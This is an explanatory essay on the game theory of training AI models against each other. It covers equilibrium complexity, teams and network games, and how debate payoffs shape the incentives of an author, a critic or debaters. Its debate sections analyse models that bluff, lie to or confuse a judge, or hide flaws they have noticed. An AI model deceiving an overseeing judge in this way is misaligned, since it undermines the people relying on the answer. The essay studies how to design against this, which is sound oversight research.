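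*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes that, with suitable learning rates, a family of training methods that includes multiplicative weights follows the same path in a strategically zero-sum game as in the underlying zero-sum game.

Departing from zero-sum payoffs can even help the designer. With the bounty, the author bluffs one time in seven, as it would in the zero-sum game with a penalty of 5. But the critic gets more practice with the bounty, because it still challenges a third of the time, while the heavier penalty would reduce this to one time in seven.

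A game can pass the test even if its players are no longer opponents. At s = 2.5 the modified game passes, but in its only equilibrium the author always bluffs and the critic always accepts.

### Rank

When a game fails the test, its rank measures how far it is from zero-sum. A product table has the entry aᵢ × bⱼ in row i and column j, and the rank of any table is the smallest number of product tables that add up to it. In *Games of fixed rank*, Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald defined the rank of a two-player game as the rank of S + T, the sum of its two payoff tables. A zero-sum game has rank 0, and the modified author-critic game has rank 1 because S + T is zero except in one cell.

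Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding an exact equilibrium of a rank-1 game. In such a game, the payoffs sum to aᵢ × bⱼ. The critic only needs to know λ, the average of aᵢ under the author's strategy, and can treat the product as a bonus of λ × bⱼ for playing j. Subtracting the same bonus from the author's payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing the author's incentives. But λ depends on the equilibrium, so the algorithm has to guess it.

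In the modified game with s = 1, let aᵢ be 1 for bluffing and 0 for being careful, and let bⱼ be 2 for accepting and 0 for challenging. Then λ is the probability that the author bluffs. For a given guess of λ, the author bluffs with probability (1 + 2λ)/4 in the zero-sum game. A guess of 1/4 is too low because it gives 3/8, and a guess of 3/4 is too high because it gives 5/8. A guess of 1/2 gives 1/2, so it is correct.

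Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, turn this into a binary search that solves a few linear programs at each step. They also show that a rank-1 game can have exponentially many equilibria. The search finds only one, and they leave open whether finding a second is NP-hard. A designer therefore can't count on finding the equilibrium with the least bluffing.

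Rank-1 games can model some useful kinds of cooperation. Adsul and colleagues give the example of a seller who chooses a quality and a buyer who chooses a quantity, where the gains from trade are proportional to quality times quantity. A side-payoff that multiplied a score for the author's answer by a score for the critic's effort would also have rank 1. But if the designer offers ten bounties, each for a kind of error that only one kind of challenge can expose, the side-payoffs have rank 10. The game might still be easy to solve for other reasons, but its rank doesn't guarantee that.

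The designer should look for equivalent games before relying on the rank. If the critic's payoffs are −3A, for example, the sum is −2A, which can have a high rank even though the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019) gives a polynomial-time method for reducing some games, including some of full rank, to equivalent rank-1 games.

At higher ranks, the algorithm would have to guess several numbers at once. A wrong guess of one number shows whether to go up or down, but there is no such simple rule for several. Mehta (2014) proves in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for rank 3 and above. Her proof takes a problem already known to be PPAD-hard, finding a fixed point of a function on a square, and encodes the function in a game. The point's two coordinates contribute 2 to the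 game's rank and the rest of the construction contributes 1, so the game has rank 3 and the proof doesn't cover rank 2.

The complexity of solving rank-2 games is still open. In 2018, Adsul and colleagues mentioned a claim by Chen and Paparas that these games are PPAD-hard, but cited only a personal communication. Overman (2026) still describes the case as unresolved in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*.

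Designers who can accept an approximate equilibrium can use games of higher rank. For any fixed rank, Kannan and Theobald's method finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, although the time grows exponentially with the rank. Mehta's hardness result therefore matters only at accuracies far finer than training is likely to reach, and a game of rank 3 or 4 may be manageable in practice.

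Overman's own result concerns a player that knows how its opponent learns and plans around it. In a zero-sum game against a continuous version of multiplicative weights, the planner's total reward depends only on how much it uses each action, not on the order, so the best plan is easy to find. In rank-1 games, Overman proves that even approximating the planner's best reward is NP-hard. The proof uses games where the planner's side-payoff depends only on the learner's action. Each round is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game, but over many rounds the planner can influence its side-payoff by steering the learner.

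In one of Overman's examples, each player has two actions. At one learning rate, the planner does best by forgoing all reward for the first 20% of the time to teach the learner a habit, then exploiting that habit. This earns the planner about 10% more than any constant strategy. The designer can rely on strategic equivalence only if the models don't plan around each other's training.

### Colonel Blotto

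In the game Colonel Blotto, two players divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and each player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from each battlefield. Researchers use the game to model elections and the allocation of security resources. A player with 100 soldiers and 10 battlefields has about 4.3 trillion possible allocations, but efficient algorithms can still find an equilibrium if the payoffs are constant-sum.

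*The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium becomes PPAD-hard when the payoffs are general-sum, even with only two battlefields. In the paper's hard games, sending more soldiers to a battlefield never lowers a player's own payoff there and never raises the opponent's. A designer therefore can't conclude that a game is tractable just because the players look like rivals on every battlefield.

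Low rank restores tractability in Blotto too. Pollatos and Kontogiannis ignore terms that depend on only one player's allocation and measure the rank of what remains. For any fixed rank, their algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of soldiers, the number of battlefields and 1/ε. They also cite Kaźmierowski's result that a version in which soldiers cost money reduces to a zero-sum game with one extra battlefield.

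With more than two players, the rule for ties can change how hard an equilibrium is to find. Suppose players send soldiers to battlefields, which they may value differently, and whoever sends the most soldiers to a battlefield wins its value. If every player tied for first place gets the full value, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in pure strategies, but if tied players split the value equally, even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find with five players.

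### Small side-payoffs

If the side-payoffs are small, the designer can ignore them and solve the zero-sum part. Suppose every entry of S and T lies between 0 and s, and let x and y be equilibrium strategies for A. Then x and y are an s-approximate equilibrium of the full game:

1. If the author switches from x to another strategy, its payoff from A can't rise, because x is a best response to y in the zero-sum part.
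2. The author's average side-payoff was at least 0 before the switch and is at most s afterwards, so it rises by at most s.
3. The author therefore gains at most s in total. The same argument applies to the critic, with −A and T.

Suppose the players keep their original equilibrium strategies in the modified game with s = 1, so the author is careful 2/3 of the time and the critic challenges 1/3 of the time. The author earns 5/9 on average. Always bluffing would earn it −1/3 + 2/3 × 2 = 1, a gain of 4/9. The critic could gain 1/9 by always accepting. Both gains are within the bound of 1. For other values of s, the author's gain is 4s/9 and the critic's is s/9.

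Models that train on the full game have a similar guarantee. If each player's average regret is at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε + 2s by switching from their average strategy. The earlier proof for zero-sum games relied on the players' average payoffs adding to zero. With side-payoffs, they add to between 0 and 2s, which raises the limit on either player's gain by at most 2s.

These bounds limit the players' incentives to deviate, but even a tiny side-payoff can completely change how they play. Suppose the author can also hedge for a guaranteed payoff of 1/3, and that hedging was an optimal strategy in the original game. For any positive s, at least one of being careful and bluffing earns the author more than 1/3, whatever the critic's strategy is. The author therefore never hedges in any equilibrium, and bluffs slightly more than a third of the time.

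### Games in which players take turns

A general-sum game is also easy to solve if the players move in turn and see every earlier move. Backward induction solves it by starting at the last decisions in the game tree and picking the best action for the player who moves there. It then replaces each of those decisions with the resulting payoffs and repeats the process for the decisions before them.

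Suppose the critic in the modified game can see whether an answer is a bluff before responding, and s = 1. The critic gets 0 by accepting any answer, 1 by challenging a bluff, and −1 by challenging a careful answer, so it challenges only bluffs. The author can therefore expect −1 from bluffing and 0 from being careful, so it is careful.

Backward induction considers each decision once, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. The earlier ten-turn debate with two choices per turn has 1,023 decisions, so solving it takes 1,023 comparisons, whether or not the payoffs are zero-sum. The PPAD-hard games are different because each player has to choose without seeing the other's move. PPAD-hardness is therefore a weak argument for zero-sum payoffs in a debate where the models take turns and the reward depends only on the public transcript.

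The argument becomes stronger again when some information is hidden. A critic usually sees the author's text but not whether the author checked it, so the critic can't treat careful answers and bluffs as separate cases. Simultaneous opening statements cause the same problem. Even when an equilibrium is easy to compute in principle, training might not reach it, and the tree of possible texts is still too large to search.

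Zero-sum payoffs also guarantee that every equilibrium in these games has the same value. This fails at s = 2, where a critic that sees a bluff gets 1 whether it challenges or accepts. If it would challenge, the author does best by being careful and gets 0. If it would accept, the author bluffs and gets 3. Both outcomes are consistent with backward induction, so the author's honesty depends on how the critic breaks the tie.

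### Correlated equilibrium

A designer who can't count on finding a Nash equilibrium can aim for a correlated equilibrium instead. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends one to each player. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. For example, a traffic signal could tell two drivers on a narrow road to both keep left or both keep right, with equal probability.

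Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the mediator recommends action i to the author and j to the critic, and let aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ be their payoffs. A correlated equilibrium is any solution of these linear constraints:

- for all author actions i and k, the sum over j of pᵢⱼ × (aᵢⱼ − aₖⱼ) is at least 0
- for all critic actions j and l, the sum over i of pᵢⱼ × (bᵢⱼ − bᵢₗ) is at least 0
- the probabilities pᵢⱼ are non-negative and add to 1

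The first line means that an author told to play i can't gain by playing k instead, and the second line sets the same condition for the critic. The designer can also choose a quantity to maximise, such as the probability of careful answers. A linear program then finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest value of that quantity in polynomial time, whereas finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest value can be NP-hard.

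In the modified author-critic game with s = 1, the correlated-equilibrium constraints order the probabilities of the four cells in a cycle: challenged careful answer ≥ accepted careful answer ≥ accepted bluff ≥ challenged bluff ≥ challenged careful answer. All four probabilities must therefore be 1/4, so the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

This is an instance of a general result from *Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978). Strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which correlation can never improve on a Nash equilibrium that uses every action, so correlation can help most in games further from zero-sum.

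The linear program has a variable for every cell, so it becomes too large for games with many turns. In the ten-turn debate, a mediator who recommended complete plans would have about 10³⁰⁸ pairs to choose from. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* shows that this problem is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, for any number of players with perfect recall. The algorithm has three steps:

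1. Find a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a PPAD problem.
2. Replace it with a short list of joint plans and a probability for each, chosen so that every possible gain from disobeying stays the same.
3. Use a linear program to adjust the probabilities until the correlated equilibrium is exact.

If the game has N possible endings, the list needs at most 1 + N(N − 1) joint plans, or about a million for a game with 1,024 endings. For two players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the list must stay within certain limits of roughly this size. Without such a limit, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

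Finding a correlated equilibrium is easier if the mediator reveals each recommendation only when a player reaches the decision it applies to. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for this case. When the mediator recommends complete plans, though, the designer can't efficiently choose a good equilibrium, because deciding whether any equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given amount is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

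## Zero-sum training of neural networks and teams

The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games assume that each player chooses probabilities for its actions. A developer instead trains the weights of neural networks, and may train more than two networks. Either change can make a zero-sum game as hard to solve as a general-sum one.

### Payoffs that depend on network weights

Von Neumann's minimax theorem needs a payoff that is concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's. Concave means that the payoff from a choice halfway between two others is at least the average of their payoffs, and convex means that it is at most the average. The payoff meets these conditions when players choose probabilities, but generally not when they choose network weights, because a network with weights halfway between those of two good networks may produce nonsense. The survey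 *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the minimax theorem does not hold in general when the payoff fails these conditions.

The minimax theorem's conclusion can fail even when each player controls only one variable. Suppose a defender picks a point x between 0 and 1 to guard, an attacker picks a point y in the same range to attack, and the attacker wins (x − y)² from the defender. If the defender commits first, its best choice is the middle, and it loses 1/4. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the same point and loses nothing. The min-max is 1/4 and the max-min is 0, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) use this payoff as their example in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, and prove that deciding whether such a game has even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard.

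Randomising restores the value here. If the attacker picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, it wins at least 1/4 on average, whatever the defender does. Language models do randomise, but training can change their probabilities only by changing the weights, so the payoff is still not concave in the weights.

Researchers therefore aim for a first-order stationary point, which is weaker than an equilibrium. It is a pair of choices at which neither player's payoff slopes upward in any direction that player can move. For a variable restricted to values between 0 and 1, this means that either the slope is zero, or the variable is at an end of its range and the slope points outwards. An approximate stationary point allows upward slopes of up to ε. Daskalakis and colleagues show that smooth payoffs always have approximate stationary points, and that these are essentially the points where gradient training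 stops.

A stationary point can be far from an equilibrium. In the guarding game, every point with x = y is stationary because the slope of (x − y)² is zero there, yet the attacker could win at least 1/4 by moving to one end. The author-critic game can have the same problem, for example if the author has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and is careful with probability w². At w = 0 the slope is zero, whatever the critic does. An author that always bluffs and a critic that always challenges are then at a stationary point, even though the author loses 1 in every round and would win 1 by being careful.

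### The cost of finding a stationary point

Finding a stationary point is easy for a single network with a fixed objective, because gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations. Daskalakis and colleagues explain why a second network with the opposite objective makes the problem harder. When two players minimise the same function, every improving step lowers it, so their path can't loop and the function's value measures their progress. When they have opposite objectives, one player's steps lower the function and the other's raise it, so their path can return to its start or pass through the same few values for an extremely long time.

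Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete, but only for games with coupled constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may choose. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives a much simpler proof. It also shows that if the two players face different coupled constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is linear in each player's choice. In most training games, one network's weights don't limit the other's, so these results didn't apply.

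Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed this gap in February by proving PPAD-hardness when each player's variables range freely between 0 and 1. Many hardness proofs for general-sum games make one player imitate another. This is difficult in a zero-sum game because if one player gains by matching its opponent, the opponent gains by getting away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead use the gap between the players to store information:

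1. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit with loops. The task is to label each node 0, 1 or undefined so that every gate's rule holds.
2. Each node gets its own variables for both players. It counts as 1 if the players' values are far apart and as 0 if they are close together.
3. When a node should be 0, the payoff from its variables is a multiple of the squared gap. One of the players always gains by closing the gap, so at a stationary point it has closed.
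4. When a node should be 1, an extra term pushes the players apart. But Brouwer's theorem implies that this term must have a stationary point at which the players' values are equal, so the push can fail.
5. They choose the term so that any such failure solves another PPAD-hard problem, which is to find where a linear flow inside a box comes to rest.

Every stationary point therefore yields either a valid labelling of the circuit or a solution to the flow problem. However, a node's variables also affect the gates it feeds, which adds an unknown amount to the multiple in step 3. Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each node many copies of its variables and add a different known amount to each copy, so that the known and unknown amounts nearly cancel in some copies.

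This result would mean little if PPAD turned out to be easy. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) removes that dependence for algorithms, such as gradient training, that use only the values of the payoff and its gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, these algorithms need a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables, even at moderate accuracy and with unlimited computation between evaluations.

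Simple payoffs can be just as hard as the complicated ones in these proofs. In June 2026, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues) extended PPAD-hardness to quadratic payoffs in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. But if the payoff is concave in the maximising player's choice, an approximate stationary point can be found in time polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε, even if the payoff is not convex in the other player's choice. A developer who trains one network against a fixed list of attacks, and adjusts only how often each attack appears, is in this easier case.

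Games with one variable per player can be hard to solve too, but only at very fine accuracy. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stationary point is CLS-hard in this case. CLS is the part of PPAD whose problems can also be solved by repeatedly improving a score, although this may take exponentially many steps. The paper also shows that a deterministic algorithm needs at least about 1/√ε evaluations to reach accuracy ε. At moderate accuracy, an algorithm can check a fine grid of points, so this result matters much less for training than the results for games with many variables.

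Even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee that training settles. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a quadratic zero-sum game with three variables per player whose stationary points form a closed loop of six edges and one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule can both leave all these points fixed and draw every starting point stably towards the set. Such a rule would shrink a solid box onto a loop without moving the loop, which is topologically impossible without tearing the box.

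This barrier covers optimistic updates, momentum and changing step sizes, but not randomised methods or rules that converge to one selected stationary point. Most neural network training uses random batches of data, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

### Three players and teams

With three players, zero-sum payoffs no longer restrict a game. As *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out, any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. In the modified author-critic game, where both players gain s from an accepted bluff, the third player would lose 2s each time. The author and critic still have the same incentives, so the equilibria don't change. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games,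 and finding an equilibrium in them is PPAD-hard.

A more natural extension has two opposing teams, whose members all receive the same payoff but choose their strategies separately. Suppose two attackers each pick one of two exploits, A or B, and a defender patches one of them. The attackers win 1 from the defender if both use the same exploit and it is unpatched, and otherwise nobody gains. If the attackers commit first, each to its own independent probability of picking A, they can guarantee an expected payoff of at most 1/4, which they achieve by each picking A or B with equal probability. If the defender commits first, the attackers can get at least 1/2. The minimax theorem doesn't apply because the attackers' expected payoff depends on the product of their probabilities, which isn't concave.

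The game also has equilibria with different payoffs. If everyone randomises evenly, the attackers earn 1/4. If both attackers always use exploit A and the defender always patches A, the attackers earn 0, and neither can gain by switching alone. They would win every time if they switched to B together, so the defender is less safe than it looks at this equilibrium.

In June 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each team. Their proof reduces the payoff in Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction to a quadratic, then uses two players on each team to represent all the variables. The table gives the complexity for each team size, where "many" means two or more.

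| Teams | Complexity of finding an equilibrium | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | Exact |
| Many against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially fine |
| Many against many | PPAD-complete | Moderate (ε shrinks polynomially) |

Equilibria are much easier to compute when a team faces a single opponent, because the opponent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. Polynomial-time algorithms then exist at moderate accuracy. With two players on each side, such algorithms exist only if every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. Anagnostides and colleagues say their theorem helps explain why some natural learning methods fail to converge in two-against-two games. For a fixed number of players, it is an open question whether equilibria are still hard to find at a fixed accuracy, such as ε = 0.1.

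A developer who trains a whole team can often avoid the problem by giving its members a shared random number. The two attackers can then use it to pick the same exploit, which guarantees them 1/2, and the game has a single value again. Because the team acts as one player, linear programming can solve the game, although two attackers with 1,000 actions each have a million joint actions. If teammates must act on different private information, the game may still be NP-hard to solve because the team lacks perfect recall.

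### Networks of two-player games

Equilibria remain easy to compute in some zero-sum games with many players. In a polymatrix game, each player plays several two-player games with the same strategy and receives the total payoff. Cai, Candogan and colleagues show in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that linear programming finds an equilibrium if the players' totals always add to zero. The program chooses a strategy and a ceiling for each player so that the sum of the ceilings is as small as possible. Each ceiling must be at least as high as what any of the player's actions would earn against the others' strategies. The sum can't be negative because the players' totals add to zero. When it is zero, every player earns its ceiling, so none can gain by switching and the strategies are an equilibrium. The constraints are linear because each player's total is a sum of payoffs from two-player games.

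No-regret learning also works in these games, since the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. But a player's payoff may no longer be the same in every equilibrium. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, players a, b and c each show heads or tails, but a can only show heads. Player a wins 1 from b if they match and loses 1 to b otherwise. Player b likewise wins 1 from c if they match and loses 1 to c otherwise. If c shows heads, b's total payoff is 0 whether it shows heads or tails. If b shows tails, a loses 1 and c wins 1, while if b randomises evenly, all three average 0. Both of these strategies for b give an equilibrium, so the payoffs of a and c depend on a choice that doesn't affect b's own payoff.

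Small changes to the pairwise games can make the whole network hard to solve. Cai and Daskalakis prove in *On minmax theorems for multiplayer games* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the pairwise games are strictly competitive rather than zero-sum. With two players, strictly competitive games are zero-sum games with rescaled payoffs. But in a network, a player uses one strategy against several neighbours, so doubling its stakes against one of them can change its best strategy. Finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in networks that mix zero-sum games with games of shared interest. The June 2026 results show that this is true even with only two teams, where teammates share interests and opponents play zero-sum games.

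Whether equilibria of zero-sum polymatrix games are easy to compute also depends on how long play lasts. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) studies a version in which play moves between states forever and the rules for choosing actions must depend only on the current state. Even approximating a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard if the network contains a triangle or a path of three links.

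### Training a second critic or a judge

The way a designer rewards a second critic determines which of these results applies. If each critic plays its own zero-sum game against the author, and its reward doesn't depend on the other critic, the game is polymatrix and easy to solve relative to the size of its payoff tables. It stays easy to solve if the designer doubles one critic's payoffs, because each critic has only one opponent and its best responses stay the same. If the critics instead share a single reward, they form a team against one opponent. A bonus for whichever critic finds an error first depends on all three players at once. The designer can subtract that bonus from the author's payoff to keep the total at zero, but general three-player zero-sum games aren't guaranteed to be easy to solve.

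A judge with fixed weights is part of the debaters' payoffs. Once the developer trains it alongside the debaters, it becomes a third player. If the judge is rewarded for correct verdicts, its reward depends on what both debaters write, and its gains don't simply match their losses. The debaters' payoffs may still add to zero, but the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't extend to this three-player game. The developer can restore a two-player game by training the judge first, then freezing it. Each later update to the judge changes the payoffs, so an equilibrium from before the update may not be one afterwards.

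### Training beyond the worst case

A particular training game may be much easier than the worst case. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives conditions under which about 1/ε² gradient evaluations are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The method adds a penalty to the payoff for any gain the maximising player could still make with a nearby change, then minimises the penalised payoff over both players' variables. This leaves a single objective, so the updates can't cycle. Under the same conditions, stationary points of the penalised payoff are also stationary points of the original game.

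The simplest way to meet the main condition is for the payoff to have no flat directions at the maximising player's stationary points. Many neural networks do have flat directions, since doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it often leaves the output unchanged. Dong and colleagues' guarantee also covers only stationarity. One of their examples satisfies the condition but has a stationary point with a payoff of 0, even though the maximising player could get 12.5 by moving further away.

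Another reply is to treat whole trained networks as the actions of a matrix game. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced a method for this kind of game, called double oracle, in 2003:

1. Start with a short list of policies for each player.
2. Fill in the payoff matrix for the two lists and solve it by linear programming.
3. Find each player's best response to the opponent's mixture and add it to that player's list.
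4. Repeat until neither best response improves on the current mixture.

In the guarding game, suppose both players start with only the point 0. The attacker adds 1, and the defender adds 1 in response. Both players then mix 0 and 1 evenly, and the attacker wins 1/2 on average. The defender's best response to this mixture is to guard the middle, which lowers the average loss to 1/4. If the attacker keeps mixing evenly, neither player can improve, so the method has found an equilibrium. No single pair of points is an equilibrium in this game.

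Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact best responses with policies trained by reinforcement learning. The minimax theorem applies again because payoffs are linear in the probabilities of the listed policies. Each training run faces a fixed mixture of opponents, so it has a single objective and avoids the difficulty of two networks adapting to each other at the same time. But the method reaches an equilibrium of the full game only if the best responses are good enough, and training may miss a winning policy. The method may also need a very long list of policies. With three or more separate players, even solving the matrix game in step 2 can be PPAD-hard.

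Self-play has nevertheless produced extremely strong players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This shows that nonconvex training can find excellent strategies in a game far too large to solve, but not that those strategies are close to an equilibrium. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, another superhuman Go program, and it won more than 97% of its games. The adversary played poorly by ordinary standards, but it exploited a weakness that KataGo's self-play had not removed.

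Poker provides better evidence about equilibria. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a regret-minimising method to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em almost exactly. They computed a true best response to their strategy and found that it would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. Their program stored probabilities in a table instead of network weights, so its success confirms the theory for well-behaved payoffs but not for neural networks.

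In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, a zero-sum game with no comparable guarantee. A designer can therefore hope for strong play without such a guarantee, but Pluribus's winnings against particular opponents don't show how much other opponents could win against it.

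## Setting the payoffs of a debate

In a debate, two models each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements to the judge. Irving and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the zero-sum reward with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters raise these points, which the judge hadn't thought of, because each can win by exposing a flaw in what the other just said.

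With optimal play, a debate of polynomially many statements lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without a debate, a judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only questions in NP.

Debate relies on other rules besides zero-sum payoffs. In an early test by Irving and colleagues, an honest debater and a liar argued over which digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in total to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer. The payoffs were zero-sum in both versions. The debaters chose pixels by tree search, so the test didn't show whether training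 would produce the same play.

Irving and colleagues also warn that a reward for winning outright encourages a losing debater to gamble, perhaps by misleading the judge. Suppose a debater expects 40% of a panel's votes, and a risky argument would bring it either 60% or none, with equal chances. If the majority decides the winner, the debater should gamble, since it would otherwise lose. If its payoff is its share of the votes, gambling lowers its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.3. The designer can therefore discourage gambling with a graded score. The game stays zero-sum if one debater receives a and the other −a.

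### When both debaters can lose

In 2020 Vojtěch Kovařík argued that well-meant changes to the reward could stop debaters from exposing errors. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski quotes the main example, in which a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The designer has to decide what payoffs the debaters get when the judge is confused.

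Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and suppose the debater has an even chance of winning if it stays silent. Its expected payoff from silence is then 0. If it points out the flaw, there is a 90% chance that the judge follows the argument, in which case the debater wins 55% of the time. Its expected payoff depends on the rule:

- confusion counts as a draw: 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09
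- confusion means both lose: 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01

The debater points out the flaw under the first rule but not under the second. The opponent also prefers silence under the second rule, because mentioning the flaw would lower its payoff from 0 to −0.19. Under that rule, only the person relying on the answer would want to hear about the flaw.

The example works only if the 5% applies when the judge isn't confused. If the debater's overall chance of winning rose from 50% to 55%, speaking up would be worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 even if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

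A penalty for confusing the judge is a shared side-payoff, since both debaters gain when the judge understands. A small penalty does little harm here. If each debater loses c when the judge is confused, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.09 − 0.1c, which is positive for any c below 0.9. But a debater that is ahead has more to lose, so with an 80% chance of winning it speaks up only if c is below 0.3. At 95% it gains nothing by speaking up, even without a penalty. Zero-sum payoffs therefore don't guarantee that debaters will point out every flaw, but they prevent the two from sharing an interest in hiding one.

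### Rewarding a debater for conceding

Demski also sees debate mainly as a way to protect a fallible judge from hidden flaws, but argues for payoffs that are not zero-sum. In Demski's version, the judge scores every turn. A debater gets 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the debater who made that argument loses 2. A debater who concedes gets 0. The debate may end at random after any turn.

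The larger penalty is meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose a debater has no honest reply left but could still offer a convincing lie, which its opponent will expose if the debate continues. Let h be the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can answer. If the debater loses 1 point for a defeated argument, as in a zero-sum version, the lie earns 1 − (1 − h) = h on average, which is always better than conceding. If it loses 2 points, the lie earns 1 − 2(1 − h) = 2h − 1 on average, which is negative whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to end. With h = 0.1, the lie earns an average of 0.1 under the zero-sum rule and −0.8 under Demski's.

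Rohin Shah's first objection in the comments was that ordinary debate doesn't need this fix. Demski had assumed that every dishonest argument has an honest rebuttal. If some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal, and debates are long enough to reach them, an honest debater eventually makes a point its opponent can't answer. The opponent may lie until then, but it still loses. If instead every argument has a convincing rebuttal, honest and dishonest play look the same to the judge, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

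Shah also pointed out that the new payoffs create extra equilibria. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie. The second can expose it for 1 point, but then loses 2 points if the first replies with another convincing lie. If that happens with probability r and the debate then ends, exposing the lie earns 1 − 2r points on average, so the second debater should concede when r is above 1/2. Under zero-sum scoring, exposing the lie would earn 1 − r on average, which is never worse than conceding. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. It has the same cause that Kovařík had identified. Each successful rebuttal lowers the debaters' combined score by 1 point, so that score is higher if neither objects.

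Shah also worried that the format might no longer be able to settle PSPACE questions. Demski's own argument supports only NP, but this has more to do with the judge than with the payoffs. Demski has the judge assess each claim on its merits, whereas the PSPACE argument requires a judge who provisionally accepts unchallenged claims about long computations.

Demski later added a note conceding that the essay gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. The scoring rule was meant to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. But if such a debater can always find another convincing lie, the judge has no way to recognise honesty. If lies are harder to find than honest replies, the dishonest debater will run out of them even without the rule. Demski concluded that the rule would help only in quite strange situations.

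### Payoffs in prover-estimator debate

Even a debater rewarded for exposing errors may be unable to find one. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false, but there is no known efficient method for finding out which. If the honest debater has to pick a range to challenge, it will probably pick the wrong one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

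*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest debater doesn't have to locate the error. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They break that subclaim down the same way, until they reach one that a human can check.

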